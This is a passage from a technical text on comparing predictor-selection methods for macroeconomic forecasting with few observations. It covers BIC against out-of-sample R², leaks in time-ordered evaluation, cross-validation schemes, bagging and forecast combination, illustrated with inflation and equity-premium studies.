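In their inflation application, Kapetanios and colleagues forecast the quarterly change in inflation at 36 dates with an expanding window. They also fit each method once to all 212 observations and calculate its BIC. In both exercises they refit the selected predictors by least squares.

Three of their methods have not been described yet. GOCMT is a version of OCMT that allows for factors common to all the candidates. MCP is closely related to SCAD. The adaptive lasso penalises a candidate more heavily if a first estimate of its coefficient is small. They set the penalty for the lasso methods by cross-validation, using two rules. The "minimum-error" rule takes the penalty with the lowest error, and the "cautious" rule takes a heavier one whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

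| Method | Predictors, full sample | BIC | Full-strength EBIC | Average predictors per forecast | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMT | 2 | −1630.6 | −1610.8 | 2.0 | 38.6% |
| GOCMT | 2 | −1630.6 | −1610.8 | 2.4 | 31.0% |
| MCP | 9 | −1629.9 | −1560.5 | 5.9 | 19.3% |
| SCAD | 28 | −1600.9 | −1443.9 | 9.5 | 29.7% |
| OCMT | 8 | −1589.7 | −1526.4 | 4.8 | 29.1% |
| Adaptive lasso, minimum-error | 0 | −1580.4 | −1580.4 | 1.6 | 35.7% |
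| Lasso, cautious | 0 | −1580.4 | −1580.4 | 0 | −0.5% |
| Lasso, minimum-error | 3 | −1569.7 | −1541.5 | 0.9 | 24.5% |

The EBIC column can be calculated from the BIC and the number of predictors. The benchmark for out-of-sample R² is a forecast of no change in inflation. The mean of past changes scored −0.5% against this benchmark, so using the mean as the benchmark instead would raise BMT's score only to 38.9%.

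BMT does best on both out-of-sample R² and BIC, but the two measures agree less on how the other methods rank. BMT and GOCMT have identical BICs because they select the same two predictors on the full sample, the real money supply and the three-month Treasury bill rate. Their out-of-sample R² differs by 7.6 points because they select different predictors at some earlier dates. MCP's BIC is only 0.7 higher than BMT's, but its out-of-sample R² is half as large.

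The difference is clearest for the adaptive lasso, which has the second-best forecasting record but selects no predictors on the full sample. A forecaster who chose it for its score of 35.7% would therefore get the historical mean as the next forecast.

EBIC supports BMT's small model more strongly than BIC does. It also ranks a model without predictors above MCP, OCMT and SCAD, although all three forecast much better than the mean. This is partly because EBIC penalizes SCAD for the 28 predictors it selects on the full sample, even though SCAD used fewer than ten in a typical forecast.

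There are too few forecasts to rank the best methods reliably. With 36 forecasts and a true R² of 38.6%, a method's score has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard error of about 8 points. BMT and OCMT, which ranks fifth, differ by only 9.5 points.

### Other horizons and other controls

In the study's forecast table, the minimum-error lasso scores 24.5% for the change in inflation between the current quarter and the next, but −67.2% for the change between the next quarter and the one after that. The lasso used an average of 0.94 predictors for the nearer change and 1.25 for the later one.

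With about 175 quarters of data, ordinary estimation error from so few predictors would lower the score by less than one percentage point, so it cannot explain a score of −67%. Even if the lasso always picked whichever of 200 useless candidates fit best by chance, the score would drop by only about 6 points. The rest of the loss must come from something else, such as a relationship that stopped holding or extreme values of a selected series in a few quarters. The adaptive lasso's score fell similarly, from 35.7% to −58.3%. BMT scored −1.1%, and no method predicted the later change better than a forecast of no change.

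The ranking also depends on how the forecaster defines the target. For average inflation over the next four quarters, relative to current inflation, SCAD scored 56.6% with an average of 11 predictors, and BMT scored 41.3% with an average of 4.3. Kapetanios and colleagues report full-sample BIC only for the one-quarter target, so we cannot tell whether SCAD would also have had the better BIC here.

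None of these models includes past inflation, although a simple regression on inflation's last four values scored 13.1% one quarter ahead. Kapetanios and colleagues therefore add past changes in inflation to every model and repeat the exercise with a slightly shorter estimation sample.

| Past changes in inflation included | BMT | OCMT | GOCMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| Latest one | 43.0% | 36.0% | 40.2% |
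| Latest two | −23.3% | −17.8% | −158.3% |
| Latest four | −19.8% | −9.9% | −91.5% |

Including the latest two changes instead of only the latest one lowers BMT's score by 66 points, far more than the gaps between these methods in the first two rows, and puts OCMT ahead of BMT. Conclusions about all three methods could therefore differ greatly from row to row.

### Emissions with 31 observations

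In the emissions application, SCAD had the lowest (best) BIC, −70.0, with three selected predictors. BMT had a BIC of −69.8 with one, and a model with only the control variables and no selected predictors had −65.4. Over the last four years, however, SCAD forecast worse than the controls alone, with a root mean squared error of 0.086 compared with 0.072. BMT's error was 0.037.

Four forecasts are very weak evidence, especially when the selection used the same years. Full-strength EBIC would not have selected BMT's predictor, Midwest building permits, because adding it lowers BIC by only 4.4, and EBIC adds a penalty of 11.0 for choosing one of 245 candidates. *Nonlinear Boosting with Multiple Testing in High-Dimensional Generalised Linear Models* (2026), a study of high-inflation months, keeps the test data out of the selection by choosing predictors either once on the initial sample or again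 at every date.

### Choosing predictors of stock returns

In 1999, Peter Bossaerts and Pierre Hillion tested whether several formal selection criteria, including BIC, could find reliable predictors of stock returns in a number of countries. The criteria selected models that seemed to predict returns in-sample, but even the best of these had no ability to forecast later returns. Bossaerts and Hillion argued that their tests were powerful enough to detect such ability, and suspected that the relationships between the predictors and returns had changed over time.

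Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2012), in *Complete Subset Regressions*, compare selection with averaging. They forecast the quarterly US equity premium from 12 predictors, using data from 1947 to 2010 and making 184 forecasts starting in 1965. Their method fits every model with a given number of predictors and averages the forecasts with equal weights. With two predictors per model, it averages 66 forecasts.

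| Forecast | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Average of all one-predictor models | 3.0% |
| Average of all two-predictor models | 4.1% |
| Average of all four-predictor models | 3.0% |
| Average of all six-predictor models | 0.1% |
| Average of all ten-predictor models | −9.0% |
| One model with all 12 predictors | −16.9% |

They also used AIC and BIC to choose a single model at each date. BIC selected 2.7 predictors on average and AIC selected 4.9, but both forecast worse than the average of all ten-predictor models, so both scored below −9%. Estimating three predictors fixed in advance would have lowered the score by only about 2 points over these quarters, so most of the loss came from the search or from unstable relationships.

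Averaging does better because it shrinks the coefficients. When the predictors are uncorrelated, averaging all models that use k of the K candidate predictors is the same as multiplying every coefficient in the full regression by k/K. The best average here combines models with two of 12 predictors, so under that condition it would shrink each coefficient to one-sixth of its full-regression value. The averaged model is dense because it includes all 12 predictors, even though each model in the average is sparse.

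A simulation in the same study shows why this helps when predictors are weak. It has 100 observations and eight uncorrelated predictors, each with an expected t-statistic of 1. The full regression had an out-of-sample R² of −1.2%, while the average of all four-predictor models reached 3.5%, the highest for any model size. This averaging halves the full regression's coefficients, and one-half is also, in theory, the best single multiplier to apply to all the coefficients when predictors are this weak.

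The 4.1% score for stock returns benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in 1965 would not have known that two predictors per model would work best. Elliott and colleagues therefore also chose the number of predictors at each date by which number had forecast best so far, and evaluated these forecasts from 1970. The averages then scored 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for ridge regression and −2.1% for the lasso. Picking the single predictor with the best record at each date scored −9.8%.

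In these data, picking a single model worked badly whether the forecaster used BIC or past forecast errors. When the forecaster averaged the models instead, giving more weight to those with a lower BIC changed the scores by only about 0.2 points at most.

### Accurate selection and accurate forecasts

Simulations can show whether the method that finds the right predictors also forecasts best, because those predictors are known in advance, unlike in real data.

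Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, simulate 200 observations with 900 candidate predictors, 12 of them real. They choose each model's size by cross-validation and measure its forecast error on 100 new observations. The table shows results for three of their five methods when the real predictors explain half the variance. Sequential Monte Carlo is a slow random search for the best subset of predictors.

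| Method | Median number selected | Share of selected predictors that are real | Share of real predictors found | Forecast error above that of the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lasso | 34 | 16% | 44% | 18% |
| Forward stepwise | 7 | 41% | 24% | 31% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 7 | 41% | 26% | 33% |

The adaptive lasso forecasts best, although five out of six of the predictors it selects are useless. Like the lasso in Xu and colleagues' simulations, it finds more of the real predictors and shrinks the coefficients of the rest. When the real predictors explain 80% of the variance, the three methods forecast about equally well, but the adaptive lasso still selects far more useless predictors than the other two.

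Kapetanios and colleagues find a similar gap in their simulations, which use 100 to 300 observations and as many candidates. In the median design, BMT selected exactly the right four predictors in 89% of samples. The lasso did so in 37% of samples with the cautious penalty and in less than 1% with the minimum-error penalty, which is chosen purely for prediction. Among the methods that often recovered the true model, better selection did not consistently improve the forecasts. BMT, the cautious adaptive lasso, MCP and SCAD had similar forecast errors, and their ranking varied between designs.

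The real predictors in those simulations account for three times as much variance as the errors, which is a very strong signal for economic data. When signals are weaker, the results of Wang and colleagues are probably a better guide.

*Feature Selection by a Mechanism Design* (Hu, 2021) compares five scores using the same selection procedure. The procedure adds the candidate predictors one at a time in 100 random orders and records how much each improves the score. It keeps those whose average improvement differs significantly from zero, then repeats the process with the remaining candidates. Hu tests each score on 1,000 simulated datasets for each number of real predictors from 2 to 18. Each dataset has 100 observations and 20 candidates.

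With BIC as the score, the procedure found exactly the right predictors in 937 to 942 of the 1,000 datasets, depending on how many of the candidates were real predictors. With forecast error on a held-out random fifth of the data, it did so in 901 to 920. Even ordinary R², which has no penalty for extra predictors, gave 922 to 935. The choice of score matters little because the significance test excludes most of the useless predictors. The hold-out score did slightly worse, as we would expect when the models are estimated on only 80 observations.

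Hu reports that choosing the model with the lowest AIC or BIC directly did much worse, finding the right predictors in at most 159 of 1,000 datasets. These figures are hard to explain. With 18 real predictors and two useless ones, AIC's threshold should admit at least one useless predictor in about 37% of samples, and BIC's in about 11%, provided that all the real ones stay in the model. Both searches admitted at least one in more than 60%. Correlation between the predictors may account for part of the difference, but the results are weak evidence against ordinary BIC. The data also have no time order, so the hold-out test is easier than forecasting a changing economy.

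### Employment, production and prices

Wang and colleagues also forecast US employment, industrial production and consumer prices. Their candidates are 128 monthly series and five lags of each, 768 in all. They use a rolling window of 240 months, choose each model's size based on its errors in the latest 48 months of the window, and test the forecasts on the 48 months from 2015 to 2018.

One study compares five selection methods with a factor model, which summarises all the series in a few common factors, at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. Each of the six had the lowest error in at least one of the twelve combinations of target and horizon. Relative to a regression on the target's own past, sequential Monte Carlo cut the mean squared error of twelve-month forecasts by 70% for employment but raised it by 72% for industrial production.

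The twelve-month results are particularly uncertain because the targets overlap, so the 48 forecasts cover little more than four separate years.

Wang and colleagues use validation errors throughout this exercise, so it does not show whether BIC would have chosen better models. They do compare BIC with validation for choosing the size of the factor model in a simulation with 300 observations. When a few individual series drove the target, the mean squared error was 6.52 with BIC and 6.76 with validation. When common factors drove it, the error was 0.68 with BIC and 0.71 with validation. BIC did slightly better both times, but the choice between a factor model and individual predictors affected the error much more.

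*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) compares AIC, BIC and two kinds of cross-validation for tuning two standard forecasting models. One kind respects time order, and the other, K-fold, holds out each part of the sample in turn. The study argues that calculating a score out of sample does not by itself make it better, because all four methods approximate the error on new data under different assumptions. Leave-one-out validation, an extreme case of K-fold, is equivalent to AIC in large samples under suitable conditions. The study concludes that K-fold is the best practice. K-fold uses all the data for both fitting and validation, while time-ordered validation tests only on the later part.

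### How far the results carry over

Kapetanios and colleagues compare full-sample BIC with out-of-sample R², but the 36 test quarters count towards both scores. Fitting those quarters well improves both, so the scores would agree to some extent even if BIC did not help choose the next forecast. A cleaner test would calculate BIC from the data before the split and compare it with errors in later quarters. Elliott and colleagues come closest to this because they apply BIC at each date using only past data, but they study one target with few candidates.

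The evidence is also less varied than one might expect from the number of studies. Only Bossaerts and Hillion use real data from outside the United States. Wang et al. and Kapetanios et al. draw their candidate predictors from two Federal Reserve databases with many series in common, and their inflation tests probably overlap in the late 2010s. If one method happened to suit that period, both studies could favour it.

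Several authors have a stake in the result because they test their own methods. Kapetanios and colleagues propose BMT, Elliott and colleagues propose subset averaging, and Hu proposes a selection procedure. Kapetanios also helped develop OCMT. Authors know their own method best, and they choose the sample, the horizon and the settings of the competing methods. Even in good faith, these choices can favor their method, and the effect of one extra inflation term on BMT's score shows how much such choices can matter. Wang and colleagues, who compare methods developed by others, found no consistent winner.

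| Study | Data | Candidates | Test data | Do the rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapetanios and colleagues, inflation | 212 US quarters | 200 | 36 forecast dates | Partly: BMT leads on both, but the adaptive lasso is second on forecasts with a poor BIC |
| Kapetanios and colleagues, emissions | 31 US years | 245 | Last one, two and four years | No: SCAD has the best BIC, BMT the lowest forecast errors |
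| Bossaerts and Hillion | Stock returns in several countries | Standard return predictors | Later returns | No: the selected models fail out of sample |
| Elliott and colleagues | 256 US quarters of the equity premium | 12 | 184 quarters | No: models chosen by BIC forecast worse than the mean |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation with weaker signals | 200 observations | 900 | 100 new observations | No: the best forecaster selects the most useless predictors |
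| Wang and colleagues, US economy | 240-month windows | 768 | 48 months | Not tested: the best forecaster varies with target and horizon |
| Hu | 100 simulated observations | 20 | Random fifth of the data | Mostly: BIC and hold-out error recover the true model about equally often |

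## How should methods be compared when data are few?

A forecaster with 120 quarters of data and 60 candidate predictors should, at each forecast date, repeat every choice that depends on the data. The forecaster should also examine forecast errors over the whole evaluation period instead of relying on one split, and report the size and stability of the selected models. These steps remove much of the bias from the comparison but little of the noise. If the methods still perform similarly, averaging their forecasts is usually safer than picking one.

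### Before estimating anything

The break-even formula gives the population R² that a model needs to match the historical mean. In the running example, a model with three predictors fixed in advance needs 3.3% over the evaluation period, but only 2.4% to improve the forecast for quarter 121, because all 120 quarters can then be used for estimation. With ten predictors, the thresholds rise to 10.4% and 7.6%.

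The requirement is higher when the three predictors are chosen by searching many candidates. If all the candidates are useless, choosing the best three uses about 16 degrees of freedom. Using 16 instead of 3 in the formula gives a cautious requirement of about 16% over the evaluation period.

The calculation is quick, but the forecaster has to guess the population R². Tipton warns against using the in-sample R² for this because it is biased, and suggests adjusted R² if an estimate is unavoidable. Even a rough guess can limit model size. For example, a forecaster who doubts that any ten series explain 8% of inflation's variance has no reason to consider ten-predictor models fitted by least squares.

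### Repeating every choice at every date

A leak occurs when data from later quarters influence an earlier forecast. In the most common kind, the forecaster selects the predictors once on the full sample and re-estimates only their coefficients at each date, so the choice of predictors reflects the quarters being forecast.

Selecting predictors once on the full sample can greatly inflate out-of-sample R². If all 60 candidates are useless, picking the best three on all 120 quarters gives an expected out-of-sample R² of about +7%, compared with −18% when the selection is repeated at every date. Any useless predictor with a full-sample t-statistic above about 1.5 raises the expected out-of-sample R², because part of its chance fit comes from the evaluation period.

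Repeating the selection also means repeating the steps around it, such as screening the candidates, choosing lags and transformations, estimating common factors, and setting k or λ. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), a study of COVID-19 in Ontario, follows this rule by using only data from before each 12-week validation block to preprocess, construct predictors and tune. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends tuning on time-ordered folds within the training period and using the test period only once.

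Targets that cover several quarters can cause a less obvious leak. If the target is average inflation over the next four quarters, a forecaster at quarter 60 knows the outcomes only for predictors dated quarter 56 or earlier. Including predictors from quarters 57 to 59 in the regression would require inflation figures from after quarter 60.

Simple methods require only modest computation. Forward stepwise selection of three predictors, with five-fold cross-validation, takes about 1,100 small regressions per date, or about 64,000 over 60 dates. With slower searches, the forecaster may be able to update the selection only once a year. This doesn't leak future information into the forecasts, provided each selection uses only past data.

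### Fixed and updated predictors

*Nonlinear Boosting with Multiple Testing in High-Dimensional Generalised Linear Models* measures the effect of updating the selection of predictors. It forecasts the probability that US inflation will average more than 2.5% over the next 12 months, using 102 monthly series. The first estimation sample runs from January 1961 to December 2015, and the evaluation period runs from January 2016 to June 2025. One version of each method selects predictors at the end of 2015 and keeps them, while the other selects them again every month. Both versions update the coefficients monthly.

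The table shows two measures. The first is the root mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the chance that a randomly chosen high-inflation month received a higher probability than a randomly chosen month without high inflation.

| Method | Error, fixed predictors | Error, updated | Correct ordering, fixed | Correct ordering, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
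| BMT | 0.419 | 0.333 | 86% | 92% |
| OCMT | 0.497 | 0.474 | 64% | 70% |
| Lasso | 0.631 | 0.549 | 28% | 62% |

Updating the predictors helped all three methods and reduced BMT's mean squared error by 37%. The lasso did badly with or without the update, since forecasting a probability of 50% every month would have given an error of 0.5.

The study chose the fixed predictors using only data up to 2015, so these results do not measure the leak. Both versions are fair tests, and the difference between them shows the value of newer data for selection. If the study had chosen the fixed predictors using all the data up to 2025, they would probably have scored much better, because the selection would have included the inflation surge of 2021–23. The comparison is also limited because the evaluation period contains fewer than ten separate 12-month periods, and the surge alone may account for much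 of the difference.

### Showing every split

With an expanding window, the forecast for quarter 100 uses quarters 1 to 99 regardless of when the evaluation starts. A single run from the earliest workable date therefore gives the results for every later split with almost no extra computation. In the running example, the forecaster could start after 40 quarters and make 80 forecasts.

Let C_t be the cumulative sum, up to quarter t, of the benchmark's squared error minus the method's, and B_t the cumulative sum of the benchmark's squared errors. The score for a split at quarter m is

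$$R^2_{\text{OOS}}(m)=\frac{C_T-C_m}{B_T-B_m}.$$

A plot of C_t rises in quarters when the method beats the mean and falls when it does worse. Welch and Goyal used such plots to show when predictors of the equity premium had worked. The following example uses made-up forecast errors.

| Quarters | Benchmark squared errors | Method squared errors | C at the end of the period | Score if evaluation starts with this period |
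|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–60 | 20 | 21.5 | −1.5 | 4.9% |
| 61–80 | 20 | 19.5 | −1.0 | 8.3% |
| 81–100 | 32 | 26 | 5.0 | 10.6% |
| 101–120 | 20 | 20.5 | 4.5 | −2.5% |

The half-way split gives a good score of 8.3%, but all of the gain comes from quarters 81 to 100. If the curve climbs steadily through those 20 quarters, the method may have suited that period. If it jumps in just two quarters, the forecaster is judging the method on two forecasts.

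These curves are easy to overinterpret. For a method with a true R² of 5% and an error variance of about 1, the curve should rise by 3 over 60 quarters, but chance typically moves it up or down by 3.4. A forecaster who wants a formal test can use one of the split-robust tests described earlier. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) develops a test for cases where the instability affects only the last one or few observations.

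*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* plots cumulative errors and errors over rolling three-year windows for forecasts one year ahead. The rolling plots show similar peaks around the US recessions of 1981 and 2008 for four of the five targets. A rolling plot makes such episodes easier to see, while a cumulative plot shows how much they contribute to the final score.

### Reporting the models behind the scores

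The forecaster should report EBIC beside BIC, since only EBIC allows for the number of candidates searched. Stating the formula also helps, because authors use the name BIC for different penalties. The study of high-inflation months defines BIC in its simulations with a penalty of log(pT) per predictor, which is log p more than the usual log T. Its application reports scores of 318 for BMT with five predictors, 471 for OCMT with 33, and 575 for the lasso with 49. If those scores use the same formula, ordinary BIC would be about 295, 318 and 349. BMT would still have the lowest score, but its advantage over OCMT would fall from 153 to 23.

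A comparison should report both the average number of predictors used in the forecasts and the number selected on the full sample. If the two differ widely, the forecasting record comes from models unlike the one that will produce the next forecast.

Stability is harder to measure. A forecaster can count how often each predictor is selected across the 60 dates, but neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, so even a useless predictor can stay in the model for years. Selecting separately on each half of the sample is a better check because the halves share no data. At BIC's threshold for 60 quarters, a useless predictor has about a 0.2% chance of passing in both halves, while one that explains 5% of the variance has a 16% chance. Passing twice is therefore strong evidence that a predictor is useful, but failing to do so is little evidence against a weak one.

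If the candidate predictors are closely correlated, a method may switch between near-duplicates without changing its forecasts much. The study of high-inflation months therefore plots how many predictors each method chose from each of eight economic groups. The lasso chose a large, stable set, OCMT chose a large set that changed, and BMT chose a small, stable set.

### Can cross-validation replace the time-ordered exercise?

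Cross-validation is attractive in short samples because every quarter serves as test data once. The main versions differ in which quarters they leave out.

| Scheme | Quarters used for testing | Quarters used for estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary K-fold | A random 1/K of the sample | All the others |
| Blocked K-fold | A block of consecutive quarters | All the others, before and after |
| Blocked with gaps | A block of consecutive quarters | All except the block and a few quarters on either side |
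| Rolling origin | The next quarter or block | Earlier quarters only |

The first three use the future to predict the past. This need not bias the results if the relationship is stable and the model's errors are uncorrelated over time, because the later quarters then contain no information about the left-out errors. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, prove that ordinary K-fold is valid under such conditions for models that forecast a series from its own past. Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a guide to an R function, recommends testing the residuals for serial correlation first. If the test finds any, the cross-validated errors may be too low and the forecaster should not use them.

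Overlapping targets violate this condition. For four-quarter inflation, the forecaster should use blocks and drop at least three quarters on either side of the test block, so that no estimation target overlaps with a test target. With five blocks of 24 quarters, dropping three on either side leaves at least 90 quarters for estimation.

In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) found that the best procedure for estimating a model's future error depended on whether the series was stationary. They applied 11 procedures to the first 70% of each series and compared the estimates with the model's actual error on the rest. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation had the best average rank among 31 real series that passed a test for stationarity, but one of the worst among 31 that failed. For those that failed, it was better to hold out later observations, either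 once at the end of the series or repeatedly after random dates. Overall, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while time-ordered procedures tended to overestimate it. Most of the real series had thousands of hourly or daily observations, far more than 120, but in the simulated stationary series, changing the length from 100 to 3,000 made no noticeable difference.

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated autoregressions whose coefficients changed slowly. Cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates when the coefficients were constant, but with even fairly small changes in them, it often had the largest bias and variance of the schemes tested. On daily returns for S&P 500 companies, the difference between cross-validation and time-ordered validation was about 10% of the estimated error.

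Macroeconomic evidence seems to favor information criteria over tuning on the most recent data. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, tuning linear models on the last 25% of the estimation sample lowered out-of-sample R² by about 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points compared with BIC. AIC and five-fold cross-validation did about as well as BIC. Tuning on recent data did worst in recessions, perhaps because those data often came from an expansion.

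These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Cerqueira and colleagues and Schnaubelt mainly examine how accurately a scheme estimates a model's error, whereas the macroeconomic study measures how well the chosen models forecast. A scheme can underestimate every model's error by a similar amount and still lead to a good choice of model.

In the running example, the forecaster can therefore use blocked cross-validation within each estimation sample to set k or λ, and the time-ordered exercise to compare the methods. A second comparison by cross-validation on all 120 quarters is also useful because it lowers the standard error of a 5% score from 5.7 to about 4 percentage points, if the errors are independent. The forecaster must repeat selection and tuning within every fold so that the held-out quarters don't influence them. A method that does well in cross-validation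 but badly in time order may depend on a relationship that has changed.

The forecaster should add up the squared errors from all the folds before calculating R², rather than average the R² values of the separate folds. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a Canadian ship, one validation scheme often gave the lowest errors in litres per hour but a negative average R² for nearly every model. This was probably because fuel use varied little within some of its test blocks, which made the block mean hard to beat.

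### Removing the noise of the split

Noisy scores often fail to identify the best model. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026), which studies models trained on many series at once, validation schemes picked the best of ten models only 15% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice.

Part of the noise comes from chance differences in a predictor's effect between the early and late data. Hirano and Wright propose simulating many such differences instead of relying on the one that occurred. The forecaster keeps the full-sample estimates, generates many artificial paths that could have led to them, selects a model for each path, and averages the resulting coefficients.

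For a single predictor and a half-way split, this amounts to multiplying its coefficient by the probability of selection, which replaces an unstable yes-or-no decision with smooth shrinkage. By the probabilities given earlier, the forecaster uses 38% of the estimate if the t-statistic is 1 and 86% if it is 3. If the t-statistic is below about 0.83, no path would lead to selection, so the coefficient is zero.

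Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, has a similar effect. The forecaster draws observations at random, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same length, then repeats both selection and estimation on it. After perhaps 100 repetitions, they average the forecasts. If the errors are correlated over time, drawing blocks of consecutive quarters preserves some of that correlation.

Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Supplement to "Forecasting with Model Uncertainty"*, calculate the average added forecast error, in units of σ²/T, for three weak predictors whose expected t-statistics lie between −3 and 3.

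| Selection method | Standard form | With simulated paths | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC on the full sample | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.03 |
| Out-of-sample errors | 4.57 | 3.13 | 2.84 |
| Select on one half, estimate on the other | 6.51 | 4.42 | 3.39 |

AIC does best among the standard selection methods, but with bagging, out-of-sample selection does better than AIC. Using all three predictors without selection scores 3.00, better than any of the standard methods, and the lasso scores 2.48.

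The reversal is more striking when the true model is sparse. If only one of four to six candidate predictors has a real effect, selecting on one half of the sample and estimating on the other, with either kind of averaging, is at least as accurate as AIC whatever the size of that effect. Under the paper's assumptions, the simulation scheme provably never makes out-of-sample selection worse in large samples. Bagging has no such guarantee, and although an earlier draft reported finding no case where it did harm, the published supplement reports some.

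Neither technique helps much if coefficients drift. In simulations with 100 observations and one predictor, simulated paths reduced the square root of the added error, scaled by √T, from 0.73 to 0.59 when the coefficient was constant, but raised it from 2.45 to 2.55 when the coefficient drifted quickly. When the coefficient drifts, the difference between early and late data contains some information about its current value, and averaging discards that information.

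Hirano and Wright consider at most 20 candidates, so their results may not hold for a search through 60. Inoue and Kilian report in *Bagging Time Series Models* that bagging greatly improved forecasts of US consumer prices one month and one year ahead. They recommend it when the number of predictors is large but much smaller than the number of observations, which is not the case with 60 candidates and 120 quarters. An exercise that averages over resampled or simulated histories also no longer reproduces what a forecaster could have done at the time.

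### Combining forecasts

The forecaster can also average the forecasts of different methods. For an equal-weighted average f̄ of M forecasts f_i,

$$(y-\bar f)^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y-f_i)^2-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The average forecast is therefore never less accurate than the methods are on average, and the gain depends on how much they disagree.

In the earlier worked example, the squared errors added up to 55.4 for model A, with one predictor, and 52.9 for model B, with six. Suppose the squared differences between their forecasts add up to 8. The squared errors of the combined forecast then add up to 54.15 − 2 = 52.15, and its out-of-sample R² is 14.1%, above B's 12.9%. If the squared differences added up to only 2, the combined forecast's R² would be 11.6%, below B's but still above A's 8.7%.

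Unequal weights could in principle do better than equal weights, but different formulas give very different weights, as the table shows for a combination of A, B and the historical mean. AIC and BIC weights are proportional to exp(−AIC/2) and exp(−BIC/2).

| Weights based on | Historical mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.1% | 30% | 70% |
| BIC | 2% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Inverse of the squared forecast errors | 31% | 34% | 35% |

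BIC weights come close to selecting a single model, so they provide little protection against choosing the wrong one. Weights based on inverse squared errors are nearly equal because unpredictable variation dominates every model's error. Hirano and Wright show that with weak predictors, inverse-squared-error weights become equal in large samples. They also find that combined forecasts are generally better than forecasts from one selected model. AIC weights do best in most of their cases without bagging or simulated paths, but there is no clear winner when either is used.

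Averaging forecasts cannot correct an error that all the methods share, such as a failure to notice a fall in average inflation, and methods that select similar predictors from the same data make similar mistakes. Including many poor methods also makes the combined forecast less accurate. The forecaster must set the weights at each date from past forecasts, because choosing them from the same errors used to report the result also leaks later information into the forecast. The average of several sparse models can contain dozens of predictors, which makes it harder for a central bank to explain its forecast.

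### When the two scores disagree

Disagreement between BIC and out-of-sample R² usually has a cause that the forecaster can investigate. The table lists the main possible causes when BIC favours the small model and out-of-sample R² favours the large one.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Several predictors have weak but real effects | Does AIC also favour the large model? Does cross-validation? |
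| Luck in a few quarters | Does the large model still lead without its two best quarters? |
| A predictor has recently become useful | Is its t-statistic much larger in the second half, and was there a reason to expect this? |
| A leak | Does the result survive when every choice is repeated at each date? |
| Shrinkage improves the forecasts but not BIC | Does the large model still forecast better after a least-squares refit? |

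Model B's out-of-sample R² is 4.2 percentage points higher than model A's, but A's BIC is lower by 12.3. With squared forecast differences of 8, the gap in out-of-sample R² has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is weak evidence for B. B's AIC is lower by only 1.7. If the forecaster chose the predictors in advance, an F-test of B's five extra predictors has a p-value of about 5%.

If the predictors came from a search through 60 candidates, that p-value is far too low. Full-strength EBIC is then 0 for the historical mean, 0.3 for A and 40 for B. The forecaster has little reason to use B alone, and it is uncertain whether even A improves on the mean. An equal-weighted average of A's forecast and the historical mean would be a reasonable choice.

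The suspects are different when BIC favours the large model and out-of-sample R² the small one.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| The search found chance patterns | Does EBIC reject the extra predictors? |
| A predictor has stopped working | Is its t-statistic close to zero in the second half? |
| The early forecasts had too little data | Does the large model's cumulative curve turn upward as the sample grows? |
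| Overlapping targets inflate the t-statistics | Do the predictors remain significant with standard errors that allow for the overlap? |
| The forecasts move in the right direction but too far | Does the model pass the Clark–West test, and does shrinking its coefficients help? |

The first cause is the most likely with 60 candidates, and EBIC takes seconds to calculate, so the forecaster should check that cause first. If the large model still has the better EBIC, its predictors probably had a real effect for at least part of the sample. The t-statistics from each half can then help to separate a relationship that has faded from one that was poorly estimated when the early forecasts were made. If the relationship has faded, the forecaster should drop the predictor or estimate its coefficient on recent data. If the early estimates were poor, the large model may already be the better choice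 for quarter 121, despite its worse record.
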